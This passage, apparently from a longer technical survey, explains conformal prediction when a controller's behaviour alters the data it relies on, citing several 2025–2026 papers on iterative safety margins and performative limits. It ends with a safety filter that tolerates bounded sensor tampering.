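
When nobody has promised anything, designers can use past behaviour to estimate what people will do. Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a margin with a stated probability of being large enough. Suppose a car has predicted the paths of 99 pedestrians, and its engineers have recorded the largest error for each one. They sort the errors and use the 90th smallest as a safety radius around the next prediction. If the next pedestrian is like the others, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places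 in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the radius. The method needs no model of how pedestrians decide where to walk.

The guarantee needs the recorded and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) explains why interaction breaks this condition. The radius determines how the car drives, which affects where pedestrians walk. Records of people crossing in front of a slow car are a poor guide to how the same people would cross in front of one that accelerates. If engineers collect new data and recompute the radius, the car's driving changes again, so the new data are out of date too.

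Their repair adds an allowance for the change that each update will cause. Let $r_j$ be the radius in round $j$, and $q_j$ the radius that the data from that round support. They assume that changing the radius by 1 m changes pedestrians' paths by at most $\kappa$ metres. The next radius then has to satisfy

$$r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j| .$$

If the present radius is 2 m, the data support a radius of 1 m, and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the smallest safe radius is 1.33 m. Reducing the radius by 0.67 m may increase the pedestrians' deviations by 0.33 m, from 1 m to 1.33 m, which the new radius still covers. Reducing the radius to 1 m could increase the deviations to 1.5 m.

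The rule requires $\kappa<1$, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius converges if $\kappa<1/3$. The first radius must already be safe, as it was for the operator that started with a 40 m margin. Each round's guarantee also depends on the sample. In their tests, the stated probability of safety is 90%, and the method allows a 5% chance in each round that the recorded data were too unrepresentative for this figure to hold.

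They tested the rule on a simulated pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car. The radius shrank from its cautious starting value and settled at about 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed inside it at least 90% of the time, meeting the target. When they recomputed the radius each round without the allowance, that percentage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius stopped changing. It also fell to nearly zero when they computed the radius once and never updated it.

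In a second simulation, with a drone flying among five others, no method caused a collision, with or without the allowance. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they hardly reacted to changes in the first drone's behaviour. The experiment used $\kappa=0.6$, which is above the limit up to which convergence is proven, but the radius still settled at about 1 m.

The limit $\kappa$ excludes sudden decisions. A pedestrian who waits for a car at 21 km/h but walks out in front of one at 20 km/h changes her path by several metres in response to a tiny change in the car's motion. The simulated pedestrian's movements varied smoothly with the car's position, so the test did not cover such decisions.

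Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recompute the margin after each round, in traffic where the other vehicles plan their own routes. Two numbers bound how much the margin changes when behaviour changes and how much behaviour changes when the margin changes. If their product is below 1, the process settles at a margin that suits the behaviour it causes. This condition has the same form as the one in the small-gain theorem. The theorem applies to the margin the process settles at and does not guarantee safety in earlier rounds. In simulations with two and three vehicles, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods.

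Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, note that AdaptNC, a method that adjusts its margins as data arrive, controls only the long-run average error rate. An opponent could choose when those errors happen. Cherenson and Panagou's own method gives teams of cooperating robots a guarantee after each update, as long as the designers can limit how much a change in the margins alters the robots' errors. Limiting this effect is easier for a team than for traffic, because the designers know the software that every robot runs.

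Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove that such a limit is necessary. Their sensitivity $L$ bounds how much the probability of any event can change when the predictor changes by one unit. If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee a useful prediction in every such environment after the process has settled. Any method must sometimes miss its stated probability or give an answer that rules nothing out, such as "the pedestrian will either cross or not".

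The proof uses two environments that are almost the same. Suppose that when a model predicts an event with probability $\theta$, the event happens with probability $\theta+0.001$ in one city and $\theta-0.001$ in another. A hundred observations cannot distinguish the two cities. But each retraining moves the prediction by another 0.001, up in the first city and down in the second, until the event almost always happens in the first and almost never in the second. A larger sample would separate these two cities, but for any fixed sample size there is another pair whose difference is too small to detect. The theorem concerns the worst environment, so a city with a strong response may still be predictable if engineers know more about it.

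Below the threshold, guarantees are possible but need more data, by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2}.$$

This factor is 4 for $L=0.5$ and 100 for $L=0.9$. Mahrous and Di Pietro illustrate $L$ with a bank that lends to everyone above a certain credit score, where $L$ is the effect of a loan on the chance of default multiplied by the density of applicants around the cutoff. If a loan changes that chance by 0.2 and the density is 3, then $L$ is 0.6 and the bank needs about six times as much data. People who learn where the cutoff is tend to gather near it, which raises the density and so the amount of data needed.

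They also ran an experiment with real credit records and simulated applicants who adjusted their details to suit the bank's model. As the applicants manipulated more, a margin based on the old records held much less often than the stated 90% of the time. Retraining the model and then collecting fresh data kept the rate close to 90%, but the margins were much wider.

### When the measurements are false

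All these results assume that the controller's measurements are accurate. An opponent who can alter them can hide a strong response or a broken promise, or make dangerous behaviour look like the recorded data. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) describes a safety filter that tolerates a limited amount of tampering. The filter is designed for machines that use a neural network to estimate their position, for example from camera images.

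The filter assumes that an attacker can change each number in the sensor reading by at most $\epsilon$. At every step, a verification program calculates limits on the network's output across all original readings that fit this assumption. The filter widens these limits by the network's ordinary error, which engineers must have bounded beforehand, to get a set of states that is guaranteed to contain the true one. It allows the nominal command only if that command is safe from every state in the set. Otherwise it chooses the command with the best worst case, using the same kind of value function as in the aircraft pursuit games.

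Even when the set of possible states is known, there may be no single command that is safe for all of them. An aircraft taxiing near the left edge of a runway may be 1 m or 3 m from the edge, and turning right is safe in either case. If it might be near either the left edge or the right edge, no single turn is safe in both cases. The proof therefore requires one steering direction to be safe for all the possible states near the boundary of the safe set. Engineers can check before deployment where such a direction exists, but the filter must check while running that the uncertainty is small enough for the condition to apply. The aircraft must also start in a safe state, and ordinary disturbances must stay within their own bound. The proof covers only machines with a single control input, such as a rudder.

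Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with an attacker who altered every pixel of its camera image by up to 0.021. The aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter, as did all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the altered images. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds between commands. The guarantee would not cover an attacker who replaced the whole image, because that would change the pixels by more than $\epsilon$.
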